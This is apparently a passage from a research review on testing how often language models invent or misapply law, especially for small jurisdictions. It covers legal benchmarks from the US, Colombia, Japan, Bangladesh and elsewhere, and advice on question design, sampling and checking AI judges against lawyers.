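Filtering out questions on which strong models disagreed inflates the single-jurisdiction scores, but the same filter applied to the matching questions. The low scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on those questions are puzzling because their close predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the three models that had to agree on every answer.

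The pattern of errors suggests that confusion between countries does not fully explain the two models' scores. GPT-5.6 assigned the right conclusion to China 48% of the time, to California 47% and to Germany 51%, and got all three right 44% of the time. So when it failed, it usually got all three wrong, and only about 8% of the assignments in its failed answers were right. A model that had swapped two countries' conclusions would still have got the third right, or 33% of the assignments. Both models' citation scores also halved, though the questions came from the same collection of facts and laws. One possible explanation is that the models often answered in a form the scoring software could not read.

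Claude's and Qwen's citation scores hardly changed between the tasks, so their results are better evidence of real confusion. Claude failed on 13% of the matching questions and Qwen on 28%, which are still high rates for models that almost never failed when asked about one country at a time.

Smaller models had more trouble with German law even when it was the only law in the question. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters scored 57% to 66% for Germany, compared with 86% to 99% for China. The leading closed models scored 94% to 100% for Germany. Size does not fully explain this, because the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 73% for Germany and 96% for China, while the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, from an American developer, scored 96% for Germany and 95% for China. The three small models all came from Chinese developers, so their training text may have favoured Chinese law. Since even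 German law was this difficult for small models, an organisation in a smaller country that wants to run one on its own computers should expect at least as much difficulty until it has tested the model.

### Asking the same question in three ways

A tester can separate ignorance of a country's law from confusion about which country's law applies by asking each question in three versions. For example, a parent asks whether a 16-year-old is bound by a gym contract they signed. The answer depends on the country, since people can generally make binding contracts from the age of 16 in Scotland and 18 in England. In the first version, the parent says the family lives in Dundee, Scotland. In the second, the parent doesn't name a country but mentions that the gym is threatening to go to the sheriff court, which is a Scottish court. In the third, the parent gives no clue to the country.

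The local terms in the second version need to be chosen carefully. In the United States, a sheriff is a law enforcement officer, so "sheriff" without "court" could point a model towards American law. One user in the JUSTICE study asked how to address "the magistrates", a word that suggests England or Wales but also fits parts of Australia. A local lawyer should confirm that each term would identify the jurisdiction to someone who knows the law.

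The questions should also have different answers in the user's country and its larger neighbour. If both countries have the same rule, a correct answer doesn't show which country's law the model used. But a test made up only of questions on which the two countries differ will exaggerate how often users get false answers, so the tester should report its results separately from those of a test of ordinary questions.

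The marker first records whether the answer describes the law of the user's country, another country or several countries, gives only general principles, or asks where the user lives. Names of agencies and statutes are the best evidence. The UK Judiciary lists American spelling and references to overseas cases among the signs that AI may have produced a document. The Law Society of Scotland's *Guide to Generative AI* points out that asking the model whether its answer applies in the user's jurisdiction is not a reliable check, because the reply could also be wrong. This first step doesn't require a lawyer, so a small organisation can run it on many more questions than it could pay a lawyer to mark.

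A lawyer then compares the answer with the law of the user's country and, if the answer is wrong, with the law of the larger neighbour. The second comparison identifies answers that mention Scotland but give the English rule, which the first step would record as Scottish. An answer that describes English law correctly and is clearly limited to England belongs in a separate group, because it is accurate but doesn't help a Scottish user.

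The results below are invented and cover 100 questions about one small country. The third column counts only answers that don't state which country they cover or that name the wrong one.

| Version of the question | Right country, correct law | Right country, false law | Another country's law | Asks, compares or stays general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named | 60 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Country implied | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
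| No clue | 10 | 6 | 54 | 30 |

The fabrication rate is 60% without a clue and 40% with the country named, so telling the model the user's country would remove about a third of the false answers. It would not help with the 32 answers in which the model chose the right country but got its law wrong. The 25 wrong-country answers in the middle row show that the model often misses clues that a local lawyer would recognise.

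Testers should use the same product as their users, with the same instructions and from the same country. A chatbot's website may infer a user's location from their internet address, while a direct connection to the model may not provide a location. Wang and Suresh also found that a single sentence of instructions can triple the share of answers that use American law.

### Asking the user for a location

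Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when a question depends on local rules and the user has not given one. If it has to answer first, it should say at the start which country the answer covers, or briefly compare several. They have not tested these remedies with users, and they acknowledge that frequent questions slow the conversation and may burden newcomers who do not know the local terms.

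The location must be precise enough to determine which law applies. "The UK" is too broad for a question about renting a home, because England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have different rules, and Laughlin advises users to name the part of the UK they mean. The law that applies may also not be that of the place where the user lives. Someone who lives in Belfast and works in Dublin may need Irish employment law, so a chatbot should ask where the job, the home or the dispute is.

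An organisation that serves a single country can name that country in the chatbot's standing instructions so that the chatbot doesn't have to ask users where they are. It should then repeat the test with those instructions, because the errors in the top row of the table would remain. In the repeated test, the chatbot should lose marks if it asks for a location it has already been given.

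## Testing lower courts, local law and specialised regulation

Comparisons within the United States hold language and legal tradition largely constant. If scarce training text leads to fabrication, models should do worse on obscure American courts, cities and regulations than on well-known ones.

### Three levels of federal court

The American federal court system has 94 district courts, which hold trials; 13 courts of appeals, known as circuits; and the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 published decisions from each level and asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about them. On questions with a checkable answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates are out of date, but the comparison between courts is still informative. Overall, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts.

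Part of that pattern comes from one task, naming the court that decided a case. The prompt gave the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court, so there was one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case. The table separates this task from five others that the models were given at all three levels: confirming that a case exists, and giving its citation, its author, a quotation from it and a case it cites. The last three columns are simple averages of the published error rates, from prompts that included example answers.

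| Model | Naming the court: Supreme | Appeals | District | Five other tasks: Supreme | Appeals | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of court | 0% | 92% | 99% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 49% | 83% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 64% | 87% | 68% | 78% | 77% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 70% | 84% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | <1% | 68% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

When the court-naming task is excluded, no model did noticeably worse on district courts than on appeals courts. Three of the four still did better on the Supreme Court, but GPT-4 did worse. Its citation error rate was 69% on the Supreme Court and 27% on the district courts.

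Tasks that are equally open-ended at every level allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4 was wrong about whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below in 40% of Supreme Court cases and 49% of appeals cases, when random guessing would be wrong half the time. When asked twice for a case's central holding, it contradicted itself for at least 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases. Its answers about the facts and the main legal question followed the same pattern. With only 100 cases per level, the differences between appeals and district courts could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the Supreme Court is too large for that. The study is therefore good evidence that performance is better for Supreme Court cases than for lower-court cases, but not that it declines steadily from level to level.

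Abstentions can make a model appear to hallucinate less about lower courts than about the Supreme Court. Without example answers in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 31% of Supreme Court cases and only 0.1% of lower-court cases. With examples, its rate for the lower courts was 64% to 74%. Adding examples is unlikely to have made the model so much less accurate. Without them, it had probably declined to quote the lower-court opinions, and the study counts an abstention as a non-hallucination.

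### Famous cases and influential courts

Comparing cases from the same court avoids the problem of unequal numbers of answers. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by prominence, measured by how often other cases cite them, with more weight given to citations from cases that are themselves often cited. Error rates fell as prominence rose, but for every model except Llama 2, they fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile. If the same is true of statutes, a few questions about a small country's best-known laws would make a model look much more reliable than it is on the rest.

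The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and worst on the oldest and newest cases. Commentary on a decision takes years to build up, which could explain the poor results for new cases even when the decision itself was in the training text.

Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second, Third and First, on the east coast. They did worse on circuits in the middle of the country and worst on the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. result does not fit the idea that models do best on influential courts. A possible but untested explanation is that the D.C. Circuit owes much of its influence to technical disputes over federal agencies' rules, which matter a great deal to specialists but may attract little general discussion.

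The ranking of circuits may also reflect which courts the models name when guessing. A model that answered "Ninth Circuit" whenever it had no information about a case would still name the court correctly for every Ninth Circuit case. Dahl and colleagues found that the models named well-known courts and judges too often. Llama 2, for instance, credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice. The study's data are public, so anyone could recalculate the circuit results without the court-naming task to see how much of the ranking remains.

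### Low scores in a well-covered country

American case law is among the best-documented bodies of law in the world, yet models can score close to zero on it. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on closed-book questions built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. In one task, a lawyer describes a client's problem, such as criminal charges against a New Jersey passenger after police searched a car without a warrant. The model must list the cases the court cited in the original opinion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

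The scoring is strict. Suppose the court cited 20 cases and the model names five, two of which are on the court's list. Then 40% of the model's citations match, and it has found 10% of the court's. The score, which combines the two shares, is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.16$$

or 16 out of 100. The other three cases could be real and useful to the lawyer, but they count as errors because this particular court did not cite them.

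The same problem affects the study's "misleading answer rate", which was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. This is the share of answers scoring 40 points or fewer that name at least one specific case. The answer with 16 points would count as misleading even if all five of its cases were real. The rate shows that the models seldom abstained when they did badly, but it doesn't measure how many of their answers contained invented cases. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, miscited, irrelevant and possibly relevant ones, but published no counts.

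The prompt also encouraged guessing by telling the models to list the relevant cases directly. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction not to guess, the rate on the citation tasks fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and to 98% for Mistral 7B, but neither model's citations became more accurate.

These results show that testing a small country on its own can mislead. If the best model scored 5 on the same task built from Maltese judgments, it would be less than two points below the American score of 6.8, but without that comparison the result would look like clear proof of thin coverage. The task is also too hard to reveal a much larger gap, since 6.8 leaves little room for a lower score. The filtered questions of Yang and colleagues have the opposite problem, because strong models get nearly all of them right. A test can show a gap most clearly if models answer perhaps half to four-fifths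 of the questions correctly for the well-covered country.

### States, cities and tribes

Two studies make similar comparisons using state statutes and official figures. In Curran and colleagues' Sydney results, models did worse on a state tenancy act than on a federal employment act. In the United States, Feng checked whether models' wrong answers about one state's Medicaid limits were another state's limits. Feng counted an answer as a substitution only if the model gave the same figure twice and that figure appeared nowhere in the records of the state it was asked about. By this rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 substituted another state's current limit on 10 of 153 items and GPT-5.6 Sol on 25.

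Counting every wrong answer that matched some other state's limit would have produced three to five times as many substitutions. But many of those answers also matched the state's own limit from an earlier year, or the same limit expressed differently. A tester who suspects that a model has used a neighbour's rules should therefore first check the answer against the place's own older rules.

Errors in the answer key can also create a false gap between places. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance to three research tools that search legal texts. Westlaw AI got 58% right, Lexis+ AI 64% and STARA, which some of the researchers had helped build, 83%. Because the tools used retrieval, these scores provide little evidence about the effect of training text. The team also checked 181 "yes" answers from STARA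 that were wrong according to the key, and found that 135 were right. Federal government lawyers had compiled the key over about six months and had missed those provisions. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

A model that knew the law perfectly would therefore have appeared to get at least 8% of the questions wrong. Afane and colleagues found no omissions for Arizona but nine for Michigan, out of 31 questions, so a perfect model would have scored 100% for Arizona and 71% for Michigan. A small country's legal aid body, with far less time and money, could easily make as many mistakes in its own answer key.

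City and county ordinances, which cover matters such as zoning, noise and business licences, may be harder still for models because the texts are scattered. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, collected the codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, about seven million pages. No central register lists where each code is, and the companies that host most of them design their websites for browsers and obstruct automated downloads. This makes thin coverage in training data plausible, but it does not show what model developers managed to collect.

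Peskoff and colleagues have not yet tested how well models know these codes. They released the texts for 2,309 counties and plan to share about 7,000 others only with researchers who sign an agreement, so that future tests can use texts the models have not seen. The split also creates a natural experiment comparing how much later models improve on the released and withheld codes. Testers would have to compare improvements rather than scores because the released codes tend to be the longest and may differ in other ways.

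A test of local law also has to establish which level of government sets the rule that applies. A state statute may override a county ordinance, and a county's rule might not apply inside a city.

The United States also has more than 570 federally recognised tribes, many with their own codes and courts. No published test appears to measure how accurately models answer questions about tribal law.

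### Specialised rules and questions about several places

Specialised law is not always difficult for AI tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. All of them scored at least 98% on a question about new thresholds in a rule for commodity traders. The question named the rule and could be answered from a single official notice. Scores varied much more on a question about whether California law gives investors a remedy when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took it to be about real estate or missed the right provisions.

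Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions about several jurisdictions than on the others, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both. One of these 14 questions was how many of the 50 states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The answer was three, one of which was about to repeal its law. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, sources 40% and presentation 10%.

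This does not show that the tools had less knowledge of small states. The lawyers also did worse here, which suggests that the questions were harder for everyone. Some failures were technical, since one product timed out on the 50-state question and another relied on an incomplete summary. The products could also search for sources, and the prompts specified which jurisdictions to search. Fourteen questions are also too few for a precise estimate.

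*RIRAG* (2024) may be the most useful existing material for testing a small regulatory regime. It contains 27,969 questions on the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone that has its own regulator and applies English common law. Each question comes with the passages that answer it, and 76% of those in the test set need only one passage. The questions were designed to test retrieval, but a tester could also ask them closed-book and use the passages as the answer key.

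The questions would need some editing first. Some refer to "the Regulator" or "these Regulations" without naming the free zone, so a model might reasonably answer from British rules. Others, such as a request for case studies of misconduct, have no single correct answer. The collection has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

### Sampling a specialised regime

A tester writing new questions should first list the regime's legal instruments: the act, the regulations made under it, and any notices that set fees, quotas or forms. Regulations can outnumber statutes. Hariri and Ho's collection contains 2.2 million sections of regulations from 45 states and 1.8 million sections of statutes from all 50.

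The tester should then divide the provisions by level and by date of last amendment, and draw questions from every group. The invented example below is a small country's fishing regime with 600 provisions. "Recent" means last amended around or after the date when the model's training data ends.

| Group | Provisions | Questions asked | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, older text | 60 | 20 | 10% |
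| Act, recent | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| Regulations, older text | 300 | 20 | 50% |
| Regulations, recent | 60 | 20 | 60% |
| Notices, older text | 20 | 20 | 55% |
| Notices, recent | 140 | 20 | 65% |

If the tester had drawn 120 provisions at random, only about four would have come from the recent parts of the act. Drawing equally from each group avoids this problem, but the overall rate must then be weighted by the number of provisions in each group. The simple average of the six rates is 45%, while the weighted average is 50%. If most people who contact the regulator ask about this season's quotas, which are in recent notices, they would encounter a rate closer to 65%.

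Among the older texts, where recent amendments cannot be the cause, the rate rises from 10% for the act to 50% for the regulations. Smaller differences mean little because, with 20 questions in a group, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

Some questions should have answers that appear only in a regulation. For example, an act might require every fishing boat to have a licence, while a regulation sets the fee. The tester can ask whether a boat needs a licence, then how much the licence costs, and then which section of the act sets the fee. The last is a trap question because no section of the act sets it. Alrajeh asked similar trap questions about Saudi deadlines.

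The person marking the answers needs the legal texts at every level, not just the statutes. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on whether unemployed people may look only for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents. STARA searched only statutes, so it could not find them.

Questions should also state a date, because a code may still contain rules that no longer apply to new cases. Michigan's code, for example, includes an unemployment benefit formula that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. Afane and colleagues traced many of STARA's remaining errors to provisions like this, because the questions did not specify whether expired rules counted.

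Finally, the tester should ask matching questions about a well-documented regime of the same kind, such as fishing licences in a large country, because fees and quotas are hard to recall for any country. If the fabrication rate were 50% for the small country and 45% for the large one, the type of question would explain far more of the errors than the size of the country.

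## Building and scoring a test for one national legal system

An organisation that wants to know how well models handle its own country's law will usually have to write the test itself. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues did this for Colombia in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). They asked 15 models 1,042 closed-book questions on ten areas of law. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 when it had to write its own answers. Part of that gap comes from how the team built and scored the test.

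### Finding lawyers and reviewing their questions

Law students at the Universidad de los Andes and the project's legal team wrote most of the questions. Five workshops produced 415. The most productive, held in person with 16 people, yielded 238, while two online sessions with two participants each yielded 33. The legal team and students working alone contributed another 669.

A legal assistant checked each question for clarity, a specialist checked the law, and the two decided together whether to keep it. They discarded only 42 of the 1,084 questions but edited 93% of those they kept. Three specialists covered all ten areas, so most areas had a single reviewer, and the team did not measure how often two reviewers would have agreed.

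The models' answers exposed some mistakes that the reviewers had missed. When Manrique and colleagues looked at the questions that nearly every model got wrong, they found an option that read "thirty percent (10%)" and two questions about a resolution that the prompt did not include. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, so those questions could not help rank them. Running a draft on a few models before the final review would reveal both kinds of question with little effort. The reviewers should fix faulty questions but keep the ones that are merely hard, because removing hard questions would inflate the scores.

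A small legal aid body may not have dozens of students to help. For part of their Bangladeshi test, Mahadi and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna draft multiple-choice questions, each tied to one section of a statute. Two of the researchers removed 20 questions, and two people with legal training then confirmed the answers to the remaining 150. Such questions are quick to check because the reviewer only has to compare each one with a single section. The drawback is that a model may write disproportionately about provisions that make easy questions.

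### Choosing a question format

The Colombian test has 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Another 682 ask for a short, specific answer, such as which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator (a person who helps settle disputes out of court). The remaining 55 describe a problem, such as a ransomware attack on a health insurer, and ask for a legal analysis.

The table shows the results for six of the 15 models. AI judges scored the written answers from 0 to 1 for correctness, by comparing them with a lawyer's answer, and for relevance, meaning how directly they addressed the question.

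| Model | Multiple choice | Correctness of written answers | Relevance of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 0.447 | 0.758 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | 0.428 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.451 | 0.792 |
| GLM 5.2 | 85.6% | 0.389 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.2% | 0.340 | 0.824 |
| Command R | 57.7% | 0.329 | 0.797 |

The 15 models rank in almost the same order on multiple choice as on correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). An organisation that only needs to choose a model can therefore use multiple-choice questions, which software can mark at almost no cost. Small differences in score are weak evidence, though. Gemini was reliably better than every other model at multiple choice, but the next three were too close to rank.

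Relevance is a poor guide to correctness. Across all 11,055 written answers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.08. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had the highest relevance score of the 15 models but one of the lower correctness scores. If a tester asks an AI judge to rate answers without giving it a reference answer, the ratings may mostly reflect how well the answers seem to fit the questions.

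Multiple choice overstates how reliable a model is, partly because of lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, Command R's score of 57.7% corresponds to knowing about 44% of the answers, and Gemini's 90.5% to knowing about 87%. Guessing therefore explains little of the best model's score. The options also help a model that could not have recalled the rule without them, because it only has to recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones.

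The multiple-choice and written questions also differed in content, which explains part of the drop in scores between them. A tester could measure the effect of format alone by asking each question with and without options. Models showed a similar pattern on Indian exams. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which models scored above past pass marks on multiple-choice papers but did worse on long answers graded by lawyers, with weaknesses in procedure and citation.

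Short questions with one exact answer suit a test of fabrication better than multiple choice, because a model that must pick one of four options cannot invent an authority. They are also quick to mark, but are some of the hardest questions for models. In Colombia, the average correctness score was 0.24 for naming the judge in a case and 0.51 for explaining the difference between two legal concepts. Of the ten hardest written questions, three asked which judge had written a ruling and four asked for an article of a 2022 statute on conciliation. A tenant rarely needs to know a judge's name, so a test meant to protect the public should contain more questions about deadlines, amounts and articles.

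Models also need a way to decline to answer. The Colombian prompts required them to cite the law supporting each answer and did not mention that they could say they were unsure. This may have led to citations that a more cautious prompt would have avoided.

### Trap questions and weighting in a test of Islamic law

Questions with false premises can reveal large differences between models, as a test of Islamic law shows. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put 718 questions to nine models. An expert in Islamic law drew the material from 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years and seven schools of legal thought. The team put a false premise in 51 of the questions, such as that a jurist required eight conditions for a certain kind of sale when the jurist required six. When the prompt included example answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the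 51 false premises, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44.

The largest group, 267 questions about whether a particular text dealt with a particular concept, was less informative. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right, which suggests that the correct answer was nearly always yes. Like the earlier questions about whether court cases exist, this group needed some questions whose correct answer is no.

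The overall scores also depend on how the team averaged them. GPT-5 came first with 67.65%, the plain average of its scores on 13 kinds of question, so the five questions comparing schools counted as much as the 267 about concepts. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 scores 77%. A tester should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the score for each kind of question.

GPT-5's reported hallucination rate of 21% also needs careful reading, because Elmahjub and colleagues counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether or not the model had invented anything. They chose texts partly for being less common online, so that models were less likely to have memorised them. This makes the test useful for studying thinly covered law, but it may understate how well models answer everyday questions about Islamic law. The team published only 20% of the questions to keep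 later models from training on the rest.

### Fixing the reference answers

A reference answer should separate what a correct answer must contain from what it may contain. Otherwise, a right answer can get a low score. The Colombian team's main measure came from RAGAS, a tool in which a language model compares the claims in an answer with those in the reference answer. The score is

$$0.75 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R} + 0.25 \times S$$

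where P is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, R is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains, and S measures how similar the two texts are in meaning.

One question is when the free trade agreement between Colombia and the United States entered into force. The reference answer gives the date, 15 May 2012, but also mentions two laws, two court rulings and a decree. If the tool splits this answer into seven claims and a model gives only the date, P is 1, R is 1/7 and the fraction is 0.25. With a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.39, even though the model fully answered the question.

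The top score of 0.451 therefore does not mean that 45% of the answers were correct. The measure also tends to favour long answers, which have room for more of the reference's claims. Models that wrote longer answers generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.78, though the stronger models may also have written more because they had more relevant content to include.

Manrique and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a second AI judge, which they used on 350 of the questions. The judge first broke each reference answer into separate ideas and labelled the essential ones, then marked every model against the same list. For a small test, a lawyer could write that list directly, and should also note acceptable alternatives and the date on which the answer was correct. The Japanese bar exam study mentioned earlier also put the date in the prompt, telling models to apply the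 law in force on the day of the exam.

### Checking whether the question contains the answer

Court records are an easy source of questions because courts have already labelled each decision with details such as its type. But the label often appears in the decision itself, as it did in the Dutch decisions in Ovcharov's test of five European countries. The Polish decisions had the same problem. A keyword search labelled 66% of them correctly, and none of the nine models beat it by more than about seven points. For French decisions, a keyword search identified the type of court 84% of the time, whereas always giving the same answer would have scored 33%.

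Some leaks come from how the tester collected the documents. The Lithuanian decisions included a website header that stated the type of case. Removing the header cut the keyword search's score on one task from 75% to 49%.

Ovcharov then hid the label names in the six tasks where the keyword search had worked. Eight of the nine models became clearly less accurate in at least four of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed. With the names hidden, Sonnet 5 had the highest score in five of the six, although it had led in only one of them before. Leaks can therefore hide real differences between models, and could also hide differences between countries.

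Closed-book questions can also give away their answers. A question written from a judgment may repeat a phrase that identifies the statute, and multiple-choice options can contain clues. Mahadi and colleagues checked the options in their 150 questions. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Choosing the option that shared the most text with the statute would have scored 37%, a modest clue for models given the statute. A tester can also show a model the options without the question and rewrite any set on which it often picks the right one.

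The marking software also needs checking. An earlier version of Ovcharov's program marked the Czech answer "usnesení" (a type of court ruling) as wrong because the key spelled it without the accent. Correcting this raised the range of scores on that task from 0.3–75% to 70–93%. Someone comparing countries could easily have mistaken the original scores for evidence that models understood Czech decisions badly.

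Mahadi and colleagues found a similar problem after giving a small model extra training on Bangladeshi law. Its score rose by 50 points when the scoring software accepted only answers in one exact format, but by only three points when they counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The training had mainly taught the model to use the format. Reading a few dozen graded answers in each language would catch most errors of this kind.

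### Counting wrong and invented citations

The second Colombian judge, GPT-5.4, also classified 5,140 citations that included a number, such as a law or article number. It rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as wrong authorities (real ones that did not support the claim) and 1.6% as invented. A test that checked only whether each authority existed would have passed more than 98% of these citations.

The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron Super 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. The top figure is doubtful because GPT-5.4 graded its own answers. If it wrongly attributes a rule to an article in its answer, it may repeat the mistake when grading and mark the citation correct.

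A legal expert and two students assessed a sample of the answers without first seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and the judge never flagged an answer that they found to have none. Every disagreement must therefore be a case where the judge missed a bad citation, so the true share of correct citations could be lower than 53.2%. Looking up each citation in the official text would avoid relying on the judge's memory of the law.

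For the Japanese test, a law graduate did this work by hand. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* used 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams and three models released in 2024 and 2025. A third of the 189 essays came from prompts that supplied the relevant statutes, so the error rates given earlier, 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws, are not purely closed-book. Excluding those essays raises the pooled error rate from 22% to about 27%.

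The next table covers the essays that the models wrote without statutes or example answers. Law professors and other faculty experts scored them, one for each subject. In the real exam, a score below 25 means instant failure.

| Model | Laws and precedents cited | True | False | Share false | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 681 | 445 | 236 | 35% | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 144 | 123 | 21 | 15% | 22.3 |
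| GPT-4o | 103 | 91 | 12 | 12% | 16.2 |

GPT-4o had the lowest share of false citations but wrote the worst essays. It cited about five authorities per essay, while o3 cited more than 30 and got most of them right. But o3 also made about 11 false citations per essay, which a reader would have to find and remove. Publishing the number of true and false citations per answer with a quality score lets readers see this trade-off.

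The Japanese and Colombian rates for wrong laws are not comparable. The Japanese annotator counted a citation as false if its name or number did not match a real law, or if the model quoted the law incorrectly. A real but irrelevant article could pass if the model did not quote it, whereas the Colombian test would count it as a wrong authority. The difference between 14.8% and 45.2% could therefore come largely from the marking rules.

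### Checking the automatic judge against lawyers

Lawyers could not realistically have marked all 11,055 Colombian answers, so the expert and students marked a sample of 323 from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. Their average score was 2.85, and the judge's was 2.32. The two scores were within one point for 83% of answers, and the two rankings of the models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

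The judge was much less reliable on whether an answer would be useful to a practising lawyer. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful, while the human team rated 41.8% useful. A half-point difference in average scores can produce such a large gap because the disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the scale. Suppose an answer needs at least 4 points to count as useful, and out of 100 answers, lawyers give 5 points to nine and 4 points to 33. If the judge gives the same nine answers 5 points but the other 33 only 3 points, it will count nine useful answers where the lawyers count 42.

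The judge's results are therefore good evidence of which models did better, but the human marks better indicate how good the answers were. Even the 41.8% figure is an average over strong and weak models. With about 21 human-marked answers per model, the margin of error for any one model would be around 20 points either way.

The judge's strictness also varied by model. On average it marked one model more than a point lower than the humans did, and another about a third of a point higher. It was stricter than usual with GPT-5.4, so it showed no sign of favouring its own answers overall, but this does not show whether it recognised its own citation errors.

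An automatic judge can also get the ranking wrong. Aftahee and colleagues collected 250 legal questions that people in Bangladesh posted to a Facebook group, and had four models answer them. Three Bangladeshi lawyers rated OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher than the other models, but an AI judge's ratings on the same criteria showed no difference. An AI judge that works for Colombian law may therefore not work for another country's, so a tester who compares two countries needs lawyers to check the judge in both.

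Planting known errors is an easy way to measure how many errors an AI judge misses. Mahadi and colleagues used two AI judges to check translations of exam questions, and swapped the answer options in 16 of them. The weaker judge detected three of the 16 swaps. A tester of legal answers could do the same by changing article numbers or deadlines in correct answers and counting how many changes the judge detects.

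### Tests from other countries

AI models have had little testing on the law of most Latin American countries. An earlier review by members of the Colombian team found 41 legal benchmarks published since 2018. Only six came from the region, all from Brazil. The same researchers tested five models on 458 multiple-choice questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico, and the best model got 79.7% right.

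*Can AI Think Like a Lawyer?* (Thaldar, 2025) tested five chatbots on three disputes under South African law, about a dog bite, the cost of storing a car, and a fire that spread to a neighbour's farm. All five identified the correct legal basis for the dog bite claim, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer about the car. ChatGPT supported its answer on the car with an invented case, *Pascoal v Wurdemann*. More often, the chatbots cited real cases for broader principles than the courts had adopted. Only Claude mentioned the statute under which a court may presume that a landowner was negligent when a fire spreads.

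Fifteen answers are too few to estimate a fabrication rate, and Thaldar notes that some of the chatbots could search the internet while others could not. A small trial is still a good first step, because it shows which kinds of error a larger test's marking scheme must cover. *MizanQA*, a much larger question set for Morocco, contains about 1,700 multiple-choice questions from legal exams, according to Elmahjub and colleagues.

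In South Asia, the Bangladeshi tests come closest to measuring fabrication. The lawyers in Aftahee and colleagues' study found invented case citations, incorrect procedures and potentially harmful advice in answers that were often well written. In an earlier version of their work, Mahadi and colleagues also saw small models confidently invent citations. For India, *Computational Law* (2025) describes *IL-TUR*, a set of eight tasks, some of which cover nine Indian languages. The tasks include classifying, summarising and translating legal documents, so good results would show that a model can process Indian legal text but not that it can recall Indian law.

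The same limit applies to Ovcharov's Lithuanian results. Models identified the type of case in 73% to 99% of decisions, but they were given the text of each decision. Some other collections could be used for closed-book tests. *La Leaderboard* (2025) includes 119 questions from Spanish bar exams, enough to estimate a score to within about nine percentage points. *NitiBench+* (2026) covers 17 areas of Thai law.

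### Why a low score is not evidence of a gap

A low score for one country does not show that models invent more law there than elsewhere, since scores on American case law were also very low. The top score for Colombia was 0.451, but the same questions about Spanish or Texan law could produce the same score, so this result alone is not evidence of thin coverage.

A high score does not rule out a gap between legal systems either. Gemini got 90.5% of the Colombian multiple-choice questions right. If it got 98% right on a matching test of Spanish law, its error rate would be nearly five times as high for Colombia. Colombia also has more than 50 million people and shares its language with many other countries, so its results are weak evidence about small jurisdictions like Malta or Iceland.

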